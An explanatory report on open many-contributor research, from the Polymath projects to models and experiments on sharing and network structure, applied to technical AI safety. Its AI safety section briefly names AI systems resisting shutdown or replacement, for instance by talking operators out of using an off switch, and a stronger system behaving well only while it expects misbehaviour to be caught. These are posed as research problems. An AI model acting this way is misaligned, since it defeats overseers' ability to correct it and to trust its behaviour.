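# Open many-contributor collaboration on AI safety problems

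## What open many-contributor research is

In open many-contributor research, people work in public, and those outside any fixed team can read the unfinished work and add to it. Its best-known form dates from 27 January 2009, when Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medal winner, asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. Researchers in technical AI safety, who work to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them, have since tried similar methods. Whether open collaboration suits their work depends on the problem and on which of several meanings of "open" applies.

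Gowers asked whether a large group could solve a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", or whether such problems belonged to one, two or three people. It was already well known that large groups could classify the finite simple groups, or search for record primes on thousands of idle PCs, because that work can be divided. He proposed a forum for a single problem, where anyone could contribute short comments, including ideas that were half-formed or probably wrong. Contributors would not go away for a month and return with ten pages. *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014), a later retrospective that misprints the year of the post as 2007, described the format as many small public contributions, in place of a few mathematicians working privately and intensively.

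He did not claim to know that this would work better, but he thought that more people working on a problem were more likely to have the lucky idea, and that a crowd would know more small tricks than any pair of experts. Michael Nielsen's commentary *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, which quotes most of the post, adds the case of the "annoying little conjecture", a side question that takes one person weeks to settle and the right person minutes. Finding the right person can take as long as answering the question, unless a public call lets that person find the question themselves.

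The obvious worry was scooping, where someone takes contributors' ideas, or races them, and publishes first. Gowers answered that a public page keeps its whole history, so contributors would be afraid not to post a good idea in case somebody else posted it first. Even so, he doubted that people would share good ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, or that anyone would bother with a very minor problem. He wanted to try problems between these extremes. Nielsen was more hopeful about famous problems, and attributed the reluctance to share ideas mainly to what hiring committees count as a legitimate contribution.

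### Three features of openness

In *Nature* that October, Gowers and Nielsen called the experiment a "fully open collaboration" that people everywhere were free to follow and contribute to (reprinted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project*, 2009). Being free to follow a project is different from being free to contribute, and neither determines who makes the final decisions. It helps to ask about all three for any project.

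*Crowd Science* (Franzoni and Sauermann, 2013) defines open participation as virtually unrestricted entry for anyone interested and qualified, usually people who volunteer in response to a general call. *How and When to Involve Crowds in Scientific Research* (Poetz and Sauermann, 2024) also defines a crowd by the open call, so a few dozen professional scientists can count as one. The skills required vary by project. Galaxy Zoo, which asks volunteers to sort pictures of galaxies by shape, needs skills that most people have. A Polymath project, the name mathematicians came to use for a project in Gowers's form, lets anyone comment but in practice needs mathematical training. *Crowds, citizens, and science* (Franzoni, 2022) counts machines and algorithms as a third kind of participant, alongside professional and non-professional researchers.

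In an open collaboration, outsiders see the work while they can still change its course. Nearly all academic science is eventually published as a paper, but Franzoni and Sauermann look for earlier material, such as data, methods and the record of how people arrived at them. Researchers usually keep much of this to themselves because recognition goes to whoever publishes first.

Projects differ in who decides what is kept, which includes accepting an edit, merging code or picking the line of attack that goes into the paper. Poetz and Sauermann describe a range from contributors having no say, through consultation, to full control, and they separate proposing options from choosing among them. Galaxy Zoo volunteers have little control over the project. In CurieuzeNeuzen, a Belgian study of air quality, residents chose where to put the sampling devices, within the lead investigators' guidelines,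 and which patterns in the data to highlight in reports. On a website, much of this power lies in moderation, which means deciding who may post and what stays visible.

Open collaboration requires open entry and visible unfinished work. Control over what stays can rest with one person or with everybody.

Several related practices are called "open", or seem to involve many people, but lack one of these. Open-access publishing makes a finished paper free to read, but a closed team may have worked on it in secret for years. Open-source release gives people the finished code. The developers of SQLite, a database program, describe it as "Open-Source, not Open-Contribution". Anyone may copy it, but the developers refuse patches from people who have not signed an affidavit giving their contribution to the public domain. Similarly, when an AI company publishes a trained model for download, outsiders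 can build on the model but had no part in making it.

Prize contests on platforms such as InnoCentive let anyone enter but often limit sharing. According to Franzoni and Sauermann, many contests first require a confidentiality agreement, and the winner typically hands over the rights in return for the prize. In *OpenML*, which presents a site for sharing machine-learning experiments, Vanschoren, van Rijn and colleagues (2014) call data-mining contests "adversarial rather than collaborative" because competitors typically do not share code while the contest runs.

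An invited team can share its data and still be closed to outside contributors. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a collaboration of astronomers, reserved its data for members for a limited time and then put it online for all astronomers. Outsiders could use the data to study new questions, but that did not make them members of the survey. A long author list doesn't show that a project was open either, since a physics paper can have a thousand authors, all from institutions that the collaboration admitted. A single author name can also stand for either an open or a closed group. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) compared D.H.J. Polymath, the pseudonym on the first Polymath papers, with Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a tight-knit group of Parisian mathematicians in the last century. Bourbaki's members chose their colleagues, whereas anyone could join Polymath by taking part in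 the comments.

### Where the work happens

The usual venues differ on all three features, though their owners can change the settings.

| Venue | Who may contribute | When work becomes visible | Who decides what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog | The owner posts, readers comment | At once, or when the owner approves a comment | The owner |
| Wiki | Anyone, or anyone with an account | With each saved edit; a page history keeps the old versions | Other editors, with administrators above them |
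| Forum | Members, who can start their own threads | At once, or after a moderator's check | Moderators; on some forums readers' votes also affect what people see |
| Chat server | Whoever joins, by public link or invitation | At once, but often only to members | Administrators |
| Code repository | On a public one, usually anyone may propose a change | When the contributor submits the proposal | Maintainers, who merge or decline it |

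How open a wiki is depends as much on its settings as on its software. After a flood of spam in July 2013, the administrators of the Polymath wiki locked it, switched off anonymous editing and asked newcomers to email for an account, so a stranger could join only after someone replied.

The venue also affects how easily a latecomer can join. Gowers found blogs too linear, because readers cannot easily tell which comment answers which, and wikis not linear enough, because the order of the comments is lost. He guessed that a forum would work best. Nielsen observed that large online collaborations commonly hold the conversation in one place and keep reference material on a wiki. Chat servers, where the AI research group EleutherAI began, are even harder for latecomers because conversation moves quickly and older arguments are hard to find. Some forums try to help by sorting posts by karma, a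 score that posts and their authors receive from readers' votes.

### Technical AI safety research

For the purposes of this report, the largest part of AI safety research is alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims they are meant to pursue. Another part is interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Both are difficult because developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then try to find out what the training has produced.

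The problems come in different forms, and one theme, switching a system off, can show three of them.

One conceptual problem is defining what people should want from a system they may need to shut down or retrain. Requiring that it not resist is not enough, because a system could leave the off switch alone but talk its operators out of using it. Researchers work on such problems by proposing definitions, finding counterexamples and revising the definitions.

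A mathematical problem takes one definition as given. For example, a researcher might define an agent that chooses whatever action scores highest on a fixed scale, and a person who can press an off-switch, then ask under what conditions the agent has no incentive to interfere with the switch. The answer is a theorem stating those conditions, or a proof that no scale of a certain kind removes the incentive.

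An experimental problem is a question about what actual systems do. Researchers might give a language model a simulated office job, let it learn that its operators plan to replace it, and count how often it interferes under different instructions. This takes code, computing time and access to a model.

### Decomposability and verification cost

Two properties of a problem seem likely to decide how much a crowd of strangers can do with it.

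A problem is decomposable if people can split it into parts, work on the parts separately and combine the results. Franzoni and Sauermann look at how much the best answer to one subtask depends on the others. In Galaxy Zoo, the right label for one galaxy does not depend on how people label the others. In a Polymath discussion, each comment may change what is worth trying, so people have to read one another's comments. The protein-folding game Foldit lies between the two, because players can search for a good shape alone or build on a teammate's.

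Dividing a problem into parts also requires a plan for how the parts fit together, which software designers call an architecture. Mathematicians have something like it in the lemma, a short statement that others can use without following its proof, and Gowers's ground rules asked for technical work in that form. Franzoni and Sauermann still suspected that mathematics is harder to divide than most subjects. They also point out that nobody can list the subtasks of an ill-structured problem at the start. So it may be possible to divide a problem only after someone understands it quite well, which is a difficulty for projects that rely on the crowd to provide that understanding.

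Verification effort is the work needed to find out whether a contribution is correct or useful. Foldit's software scores each protein shape immediately by computing its energy. Galaxy Zoo's organisers had as many as fifty volunteers classify the same galaxy and compared the answers. Poetz and Sauermann warn that other kinds of contribution may have no objective "true" quality, since scientists and contributors can reasonably disagree about whether a research question is good. An open call multiplies the effort because somebody has to look at the bad contributions too, and organisers cannot rely on knowledge of a stranger's past work.

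A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. The organisers of a large proof can state each lemma formally and hand the lemmas out. The program accepts or rejects each proof that comes back, whoever sent it, so checking a stranger's steps takes people almost no effort. Someone must still make sure that the formal statement says what the mathematicians meant and that the theorem is worth proving.

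One proposed alignment method is to train a future system, one better than people at most intellectual work, by having weaker AI systems help people judge its answers. Researchers can try this today with existing models, on questions whose answers experts already know. Success there would count in the method's favour, but it wouldn't settle the main doubt, which is that a much stronger system might make errors the helpers miss, or behave well only while it expects misbehaviour to be caught. Nobody can run the decisive test until such a system exists, and running it might be dangerous. In the meantime people argue about the method, and an expert may spend an afternoon assessing a newcomer's objection without settling anything. The work is also hard to divide, because although one person can write the training code and another can look for flaws, the method's safety depends on how all the parts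 behave together.

A problem can have one of these properties without the other. A short proof that depends on a single new idea is easy to check but very hard to divide among contributors, which is close to the case Gowers asked about. Much experimental AI safety work probably falls somewhere in the middle, where checking a result means rerunning someone's code for a few days and then considering whether the experiment measured the right thing.

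### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has split a set of AI safety problems between open groups and closed teams and compared the results, so the evidence is indirect.

Theoretical models describe researchers who choose between sharing an idea and withholding it. They are useful for finding out which assumptions produce which outcomes, such as how much the outcome depends on the way credit works. They cannot establish that the assumptions hold among AI safety researchers. Controlled experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenter decides who works with whom and who sees what. But they are less realistic, because the tasks tend to be short and have answers the experimenter already knows, while a research problem may take years and turn out to have no answer.

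Open mathematics projects leave unusually complete records of real research. Anyone can read the dated comments, including abandoned ideas, and trace a result back to the people who contributed to it. The records don't allow a comparison with closed research, because no closed team worked on the same problems under the same conditions. Organisers also picked problems that they thought would suit the format. Projects built around a proof assistant show more precisely which contributions were correct, but only for work that people can state formally.

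A forum's written rules show what its moderators want, and its logs show what they and the readers did, but neither shows whether a highly rated post was true. Reports from AI safety projects are the most direct evidence on the question. They are also the hardest to weigh, because there are few of them, the organisers often wrote them, and the field has no agreed measure of progress. Results that someone held back as too dangerous or too valuable to publish are the least documented. Outsiders mostly have to rely on stated policies and on what the people involved later chose to disclose.

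## Theory: when early sharing helps a research community and when it hurts

Researchers who read one another's unfinished work can build on it sooner and avoid repeating it. They may also all settle on the same idea and give up on a better one. Philosophers and economists have built small mathematical models of both effects, and of whether people who want credit would share early. These models are about science in general, not AI safety.

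### Dividing people between approaches

A research community can divide its effort badly even when each member chooses a method sensibly. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guesswork with toy models. They all agree that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all use it. If the structure can be found only with toy models, nobody finds it. His historical example is continental drift. Geologists in the 1920s and 1930s had apparently rigorous arguments against it, yet Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it.

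To find the best division of labour, Kitcher gives each method a return function, the chance that the method delivers the answer when n people use it. The chance is zero when nobody uses the method and rises towards a ceiling that depends on the method. In his simplest case the function is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling and k determines how quickly the chance rises as people are added. Each extra person adds less to the chance than the one before.

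Suppose ten researchers can work on two approaches, a favourite and a long shot, and only one can succeed. With n people, the favourite succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7^n) and the long shot with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7^n). Since both can't succeed, the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. If all ten work on the favourite, that chance is 58%. If six work on the favourite and four on the long shot, it is 53% plus 23%, or about 76%. The tenth person on the favourite adds less than one percentage point, while the first person on the long shot adds nine. Kitcher's formula for the best number to assign to the favourite, n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k for N researchers, gives 5.97 here.

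But a researcher who wants to use the method most likely to work will join the favourite. One person working alone has an 18% chance of success with the favourite and 9% with the long shot. Knowing that nine colleagues have already chosen the favourite makes it look even better.

Kitcher then supposed that the researchers are "ruthless egoists" who want a prize for the discovery, and that everyone on the winning method is equally likely to get it. Each person's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. In the ten-person example this gives:

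| Favourite / long shot | Total chance of success | Prize chance for each person on the favourite | Prize chance for each person on the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 58% | 5.8% | – |
| 9 / 1 | 67% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| 8 / 2 | 72% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 7 / 3 | 75% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| 6 / 4 | 76% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

When all ten researchers work on the favourite, one of them can improve their chance of winning the prize by moving to the long shot, where a lone worker has a 9% chance. The best split for the community is six on the favourite and four on the long shot, but it doesn't last, because someone on the long shot can raise their chance from 5.7% to 7.9% by switching. People stop moving at eight and two. That still leaves too many on the favourite, but the community's chance of success is 72%, up from 58% with all ten there, so competition for the prize achieves most of the improvement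 a planner could.

The priority rule in real science is a harsher version of this prize. It gives the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes. He argues that it works especially well where a second success adds little benefit to society.

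The prize can fail to draw people to an approach that needs several people before it makes progress. Kitcher's other return function rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. Suppose that on the long shot one person has about a 5% chance, two have 15% and four or more have the full 30%, while the favourite reaches its full 60% with four people. If all ten are on the favourite, each has a 6% chance of the prize. Nobody gains by leaving alone, since that person's chance would drop to about 5%, but two people who left together would have 7.5% each. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. A public call for contributors might do the same without a head, since it lets people see that others are ready to start.

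Kitcher also assumed that researchers can tell how promising each approach is and how many people are working on it. On his research page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. Working in public makes it easier to see who is trying what, but it does much less to show which approach is promising, and alignment researchers often disagree about that.

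### When everyone sees everyone's results

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman asked what happens when researchers have to learn how good their options are from their own experiments and each other's. He used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In one illustration, a group of doctors chooses between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse.

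1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
2. Those who think it probably is better give it to their next batch of patients. The others use the old treatment, which tells them nothing about the new one.
3. Each doctor sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a network.
4. They revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and choose again.
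5. The run ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Once everyone goes back to the old treatment, the mistake is permanent because nobody collects the evidence that could correct it. Zollman gives an example with four researchers whose initial confidence in the new treatment is 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two most confident try it. The new treatment is better, but both get results that are somewhat more likely if it is worse (a probability of 0.6 against 0.4). There is a 16% chance of this happening. After all four share their results, even the most confident researcher is down to 46%, so nobody tries the new treatment again. If that researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have been at about 56% and would have run another trial.

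Zollman then simulated groups in three kinds of network. In a cycle, each person sees two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one member whom everybody can see, and in a complete network everybody sees everybody. Over 10,000 runs for each size of group, groups in the cycle reached the right answer most often and those in the complete network least often, but the complete network was by far the fastest. He found the same trade-off between accuracy and speed when he tried every possible network of up to six people. In a sparse network, good news travels slowly, but a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, and the others keep testing the new treatment long enough to correct the error.

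A blog where everyone reads every comment is close to a complete network, so this result counts against open collaboration only under the conditions where it holds. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found the effect in only a small part of that range. Zollman had set the two success rates at 50% and 50.1%. With ten agents who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%.

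Larger groups also gained little from having fewer connections. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that fewer connections help only when learning is hard, that is, when there are few researchers, small batches of data and options of nearly equal quality. They never saw the effect reverse in this model, though connected groups did better in some related models, such as one with biased members who try to sway everyone else. In some laboratory experiments with human groups, sparser networks also did better on difficult searches.

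Much alignment research has few people and thin evidence, so it may be one of the hard cases. This is only a guess, because nobody has a good sense of which real communities such models represent, as Rosenstock and colleagues point out. Their practical advice applies either way. A group can keep everyone informed and still avoid giving up on an option too early if some stubborn or exploratory members continue with the unpopular one, or if the group agrees in advance how much evidence it needs before dropping an option. Both seem easier to arrange than a rule against reading each other's results.

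What people share matters as well as how many people see it. Zollman's survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) describes a game in which each person privately draws three marbles from a bag, then announces in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth has drawn two blue and one red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two red, which at best cancels out the fourth person's draw, and the next two announcements are slight further evidence for red. The fourth person therefore says red, and so does everyone after. The group can agree on the wrong colour even though its marbles, taken together, pointed to the right one.

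The problem would disappear if people showed their marbles instead of only announcing red or blue. On a forum, an upvote is close to such an announcement, while a comment that gives reasons lets the next reader weigh the evidence for themselves.

Angere and Olsson (2016) point out that if groups work on different parts of a question, they have to pool their findings at some stage or nobody can answer it. The models of Bala, Goyal and Zollman concern a single question that everyone faces at once. When a problem can be split into parts, withholding findings about those parts seems unlikely to help for long.

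### What the diversity theorem proves

Gowers's hope about small tricks resembles the stronger claim that diversity beats ability. People often support that claim with a theorem from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

The theorem concerns a finite list of possible solutions, each with a value on which everybody agrees, and with a single best one. A problem solver starts somewhere on the list, moves to better solutions and eventually gets stuck. Its ability is the average value of the places where it stops. A team works by relay: when one member gets stuck, another continues from there, until nobody can improve the result. Hong and Page made three main assumptions:

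- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution is not the best, at least one type of solver can improve on it.
- One type of solver has a higher average than all the others.

They then drew a large pool of solvers at random from a finite set of types, so the same type could appear many times. They proved that, with probability one, there are a team size and a larger pool size for which a randomly drawn team does better than a team of the same size of the pool's best solvers.

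A small example shows why. Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Solver A can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but is stuck at 3. Solver B can get from 3 to 4 but is stuck at 1 and 2. If all starting points are equally likely, A averages 3.75 and B averages 2.75. A team of ten As still gets stuck whenever it starts at 3, but a team of one A and one B always reaches 4.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's assumptions contain nearly the whole conclusion. In a large enough pool, the top individuals are all copies of the best solver, so a team of them does no better than one. A large enough random team almost certainly includes every type of solver, including the best, and by assumption those types can together improve any solution except the best one. So the theorem compares the best solver with a team that includes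 that solver and others who can improve its solutions. Thompson also pointed out that the theorem as published needs a further condition, that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that the theorem does not support general claims about the benefits of diversity in real groups.

Her objection seems right about the theorem, but it doesn't refute the weaker idea in the small case, that a less able person can be very useful if they can make progress from the point where more able people are stuck. That is a reason to let strangers contribute, but not to prefer them to experts. Zollman's survey supports a similarly limited view. In models of search, spreading people over many options helps on hard problems and matters little on easy ones, which individuals are likely to solve anyway.

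Building on each other's partial work also requires contributors to agree on what counts as an improvement. In Foldit, the software scores each protein shape. But two researchers may disagree about whether a new definition of what it means for an AI system to accept correction is better than the old one, and the team then has no agreed version to build on.

### Credit for an early idea

In all these models, people share whatever they have, but a researcher who wants credit may prefer to wait. Gowers expected public, dated comments to give such a researcher a reason to share early instead. In the passages that Nielsen quotes, he also considered someone who leaves a project when it is 85% finished and publishes the solution alone. Gowers wrote that everyone would know, and he hoped a referee would ask why the paper did not credit Polymath for its crucial lemma. He admitted that an essential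 idea in a group project is hard to put on a CV, but expected people who contributed to several projects to earn a reputation among readers of mathematical blogs.

This works only if other researchers treat a blog comment as a claim to an idea and referees and employers check the record. It also deters open theft better than it deters a silent reader who picks up a hint and reaches the result by a slightly different route.

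Strevens takes the opposite view of the incentives. He argues that the priority rule encourages scientists to publish quickly after a discovery but to keep everything secret before it, since a shared hint may help a rival finish first. Everyone would do better if everyone shared, but each person does better by holding back, so he thinks scientists need something like a social contract. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) describes this view and argues against it. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the norm that scientific findings belong to the community.)

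Heesen replied that large discoveries often consist of smaller ones that researchers can publish along the way. In his model, several researchers race through the same sequence of stages. Whoever completes a stage can either publish the result, earning credit for that stage and letting the others move on, or hide it and start the next stage alone.

Suppose two equally fast researchers, Ann and Ben, are working on a problem with two stages, each worth 16 units of credit. Ben always publishes, and Ann finishes the first stage before him. If she publishes, she gets 16 units and an even chance of the other 16, so she expects 24. If she hides the result and the stages are equally hard, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before Ben finishes the first and getting all 32 units. Otherwise, Ben publishes the first stage and they race for the second, which gives her 8 units on average.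 She therefore expects 20 units if she hides the result, so she does better by publishing.

In one of Heesen's examples, the second stage takes only a third as long as the first but earns the same credit. Ann's chance of finishing it before Ben catches up is now three in four, so hiding her result is worth 26 and both researchers do better to hide.

The general condition is that, for every researcher, credit per unit of expected time must not be higher for a later stage than for an earlier one. Banerjee and colleagues showed in 2014 that when credit is proportional to difficulty, nobody gains by hiding results if everyone else shares. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, proved that everyone sharing is also the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no researcher could expect more credit by changing strategy alone. He also found that researchers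 will learn to share if they just try the other strategy occasionally and keep it when it earns more credit.

Heesen accepts that the condition can fail, for instance when the person who puts everything together gets a large share of the credit. That would explain Gowers's doubt that people would share good ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, where the fame goes to whoever completes the proof.

Strevens's main objection is that Heesen's argument covers only results big enough to publish, and most comments in a Polymath discussion are much smaller. Heesen answers that scientists do in fact share such small contributions much less often, and that anyone who wants them to share more should give credit for them. Publishing comments with dates and real names is an attempt to do this.

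Another difference is that Heesen's model assumes somebody always finishes the project, so one researcher's gain in credit is another's loss. Strevens allows for the possibility that nobody finishes, which matters for hard problems because sharing can then raise everybody's chances. This seems closer to the position of people working on alignment.

### The cost of reading and checking

In all of these models, reading other people's work takes no time or effort. Kitcher assumes that anyone can recognise a correct answer. Zollman's agents take in every neighbour's results at once and never have to check whether a trial was competent, and in Heesen's game nobody has to check that a completed stage is correct.

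Reading other people's comments is a large part of the work in an open project. If ten people each post five comments and read everyone else's, each of them reads 45. With a hundred people, each has 495 to read, which takes more than sixteen hours at two minutes per comment, and checking an argument usually takes longer than that. The hundredth contributor may bring a new trick, as Gowers hoped, but also gives the other ninety-nine five more comments to read.

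Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, because the first person to report a finding gets the prestige and somebody who repeats the experiment gets little or nothing. Strevens defends the rule on the grounds that a second success adds little. But if many first results are wrong, as Romero thinks the evidence on replication suggests, a second attempt is worth much more.

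The models also leave out any harm that a shared result could do to the world. When publishing a result could be dangerous, any one member of a group can release it even if the rest think it should be withheld, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

Zollman describes models from economics in which each connection between two people carries information but takes resources to maintain. Depending on how much it takes, the best network for the group has no connections, every possible connection, or the shape of a star, in which one person in the centre deals with everybody else. Gowers suggested something like the star. He worried that readers of a blog would struggle to see which comments were worth reading, so he offered to write occasional posts summarising any real progress. Such summaries save everyone else a great deal of reading, but the person in the centre still has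 to read and judge everything, and a project that depends on them can't take in contributions faster than they can.

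## Experiments on groups solving problems together

In Zollman's model, a group that shares everything can give up on the better option after a run of bad luck. In laboratory experiments, people also stop searching too early because somebody finds a fairly good answer and the others copy it. To find out how much this matters, experimenters randomly assign people to groups that differ in who can see whose work, or when.

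### Who sees whose work

In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 games in which 16 players searched a map of a desert for hidden oil. Each player picked a location in each of 15 rounds and saw what they had earned there. In 24 games everyone searched alone. In the other 232, players also saw the past locations and earnings of three other players, their neighbours in one of eight networks. Groups did better in the networks that Mason and Watts called efficient, where news of a good location could reach everyone in fewer steps.

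The players had a reason to let others search. Mason, Suri and Watts (2014) explain in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation* that trying a new location helped the group, while copying a neighbour's best location helped the person who copied. Players mostly explored in the early rounds and copied in the later ones. With practice, they explored more at the start and switched more abruptly to copying towards the end. Only 130 people filled the 4,096 places in these games, about 31 games each, so a group of newcomers might behave differently.

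In the desert game, an answer is a single thing that people either find or copy. Research usually involves collecting facts and then working out what they mean. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) uses a task that separates these two steps. Sixteen people had 25 minutes to predict the who, what, where and when of a fictional terrorist attack. Each began with two clues and could search a database of about 70 to 80 facts once a minute. They could also pass clues to their network neighbours and see the answers those neighbours had entered. They earned up to 60 cents a minute for correct answers, but could not be certain during the game which answers were correct.

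The results come from 352 people in 51 runs. Shore and colleagues randomly assigned each run one of four networks, which differed mainly in clustering, or how often a person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. The first network was a loose chain of four tight groups of four. The second had almost as many connections but used some of them as shortcuts between the groups, which made it less clustered. The third was a hierarchy made of tight groups, and the fourth was a ring in which each person had only two neighbours.

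People in tight groups wasted fewer searches because they knew what the others had already looked up, but they also came up with fewer theories. Shore and colleagues' statistical model estimates about 35 different answers for the tight groups in a first run on the first puzzle, compared with 41 for both the ring and the network with shortcuts. People in clustered positions copied more, and those who copied were more likely to copy a wrong answer.

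The tight groups still earned the most on this task, an estimated 392 cents a minute for all sixteen people together. The ring earned 66 cents less, but its members had fewer people to learn from. The network with shortcuts is a fairer comparison because it had slightly more connections than the tight groups. It earned 36 cents less than they did, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

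Shore and colleagues suggest that people share raw information widely but keep their working theories to themselves while they gather it. An open research project could try this by publishing data and failed experiments immediately and asking people to write down their own explanation before they read anyone else's.

### Groups that work apart and then meet

Copying does more harm when the best answer combines two lines of work. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* with 144 students in Montpellier, who played in groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for a virtual virus from three ingredients. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, and each began a separate path of discoveries. Scores rose along both paths, so a player who was well along one would lose points by going back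 to start the other. After the third discovery, nobody could get further without combining ingredients from both paths.

Derex and Boyd randomly assigned players to one of two conditions, with twelve groups in each. In the fully connected groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. The partly connected groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then went back.

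| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the end of path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Reached the end of path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Reached the end of both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that finished both paths went on to combine them. The fully connected groups were ahead early in the game, but their remedies stopped improving after an average of 35 attempts. Separation did not guarantee variety, since in three of the partly connected groups all the pairs happened to follow the same path.

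Derex and Boyd designed the game so that a group had to combine the two paths. The result shows what happens in problems of that kind, not how common they are. Players could also learn from a visitor very easily, because the screen showed exactly how to make each ingredient. Two research groups that have spent a year apart would probably need much longer to understand each other.

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied how often group members saw each other's work. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person worked on their own route and had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve it. Depending on the condition, people saw the other two members' routes in every round, in every third round or never.

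In a further set of trials, people could also bring back their own best route so far with one click.

| When people saw the others' routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Average number of different routes tried | Found the shortest route when people could reload their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

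Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, a statistically significant difference once Bernstein and colleagues controlled for map difficulty and player ability. The difference between occasional contact and no contact was not significant. However, groups without contact had worse routes on average, while groups with occasional contact had average routes as good as those of groups with constant contact.

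Even the person with the best route in the group benefited from seeing worse ones. After two rounds apart, the others' routes often included correct stretches that the best route lacked. Groups in constant contact had fewer such stretches to find because their routes had already become similar.

Saving the best route had much the same effect as constant contact: it raised the average but reduced the number of different routes by 20 to 29%, and the advantage of occasional contact disappeared. A wiki page that holds an open project's best current argument may have a similar effect, since it saves people from starting over but also makes them less likely to try a different approach. This is a guess based on a route-finding game, and the comparison is imperfect because a mathematical argument is much harder to rebuild from memory than a route.

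### Why the results conflict

The efficient networks won in the desert game, but fully connected groups did badly in the remedy game. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, also found an advantage for slower communication. They randomly assigned 180 people with training in statistics to networks of 10 or 20 for 16 data science competitions. They ran the competitions in pairs, giving both teams the same problem but one an efficient network and the other an inefficient one. The team with the inefficient network did better every time, both in its best solution and on average.

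Derex and Boyd attribute their disagreement with Mason and Watts to the difference between the tasks. In the desert game, a player stuck on a mediocre spot can try any other place on the map in the next round. In the remedy game, the good mixtures become available only after somebody has made the earlier discoveries, which look unattractive to anyone already doing well on the other path.

Part of the conflict may also come from how the networks are described. Shore and colleagues point out that people explored more in Mason and Watts's efficient networks, which seems to contradict earlier simulations in which people explored more in inefficient ones. The results are consistent if the networks are compared by clustering instead, because in both cases people explored less when their neighbours were all connected to each other. Mason and Watts did not test a network in which everyone could see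 everyone else, so their result is not direct evidence about a blog where all contributors read all the comments.

Which network works best also depends on how people choose what to copy. Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic simulated groups on ten networks in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016). When people copied whoever had the best score, networks that spread information more slowly did better in the long run. When they copied the most common answer among the people they could see, networks that spread information quickly did better, because groups that copy this way take longer to settle on one answer.

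People in these games usually copy a complete answer, but in a Polymath discussion they are more likely to add a step to somebody else's. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates people with different skills who can both copy and collaborate. Groups that collaborated could beat their own best members, and the best network depended on how often people did each. This is a plausible reason why open mathematics might avoid some of the harm that full connection does in the remedy game, but it comes from a model, not an experiment with people.

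Alignment research probably shares some features with the remedy game. It can take months to learn an approach well enough to contribute, and after that a beginner's results on a rival approach may look poor by comparison. If the eventual answer needs parts of both approaches, it would help to let small groups work separately for a while before they compare results. If it needs only one, working separately would mostly delay the spread of good results.

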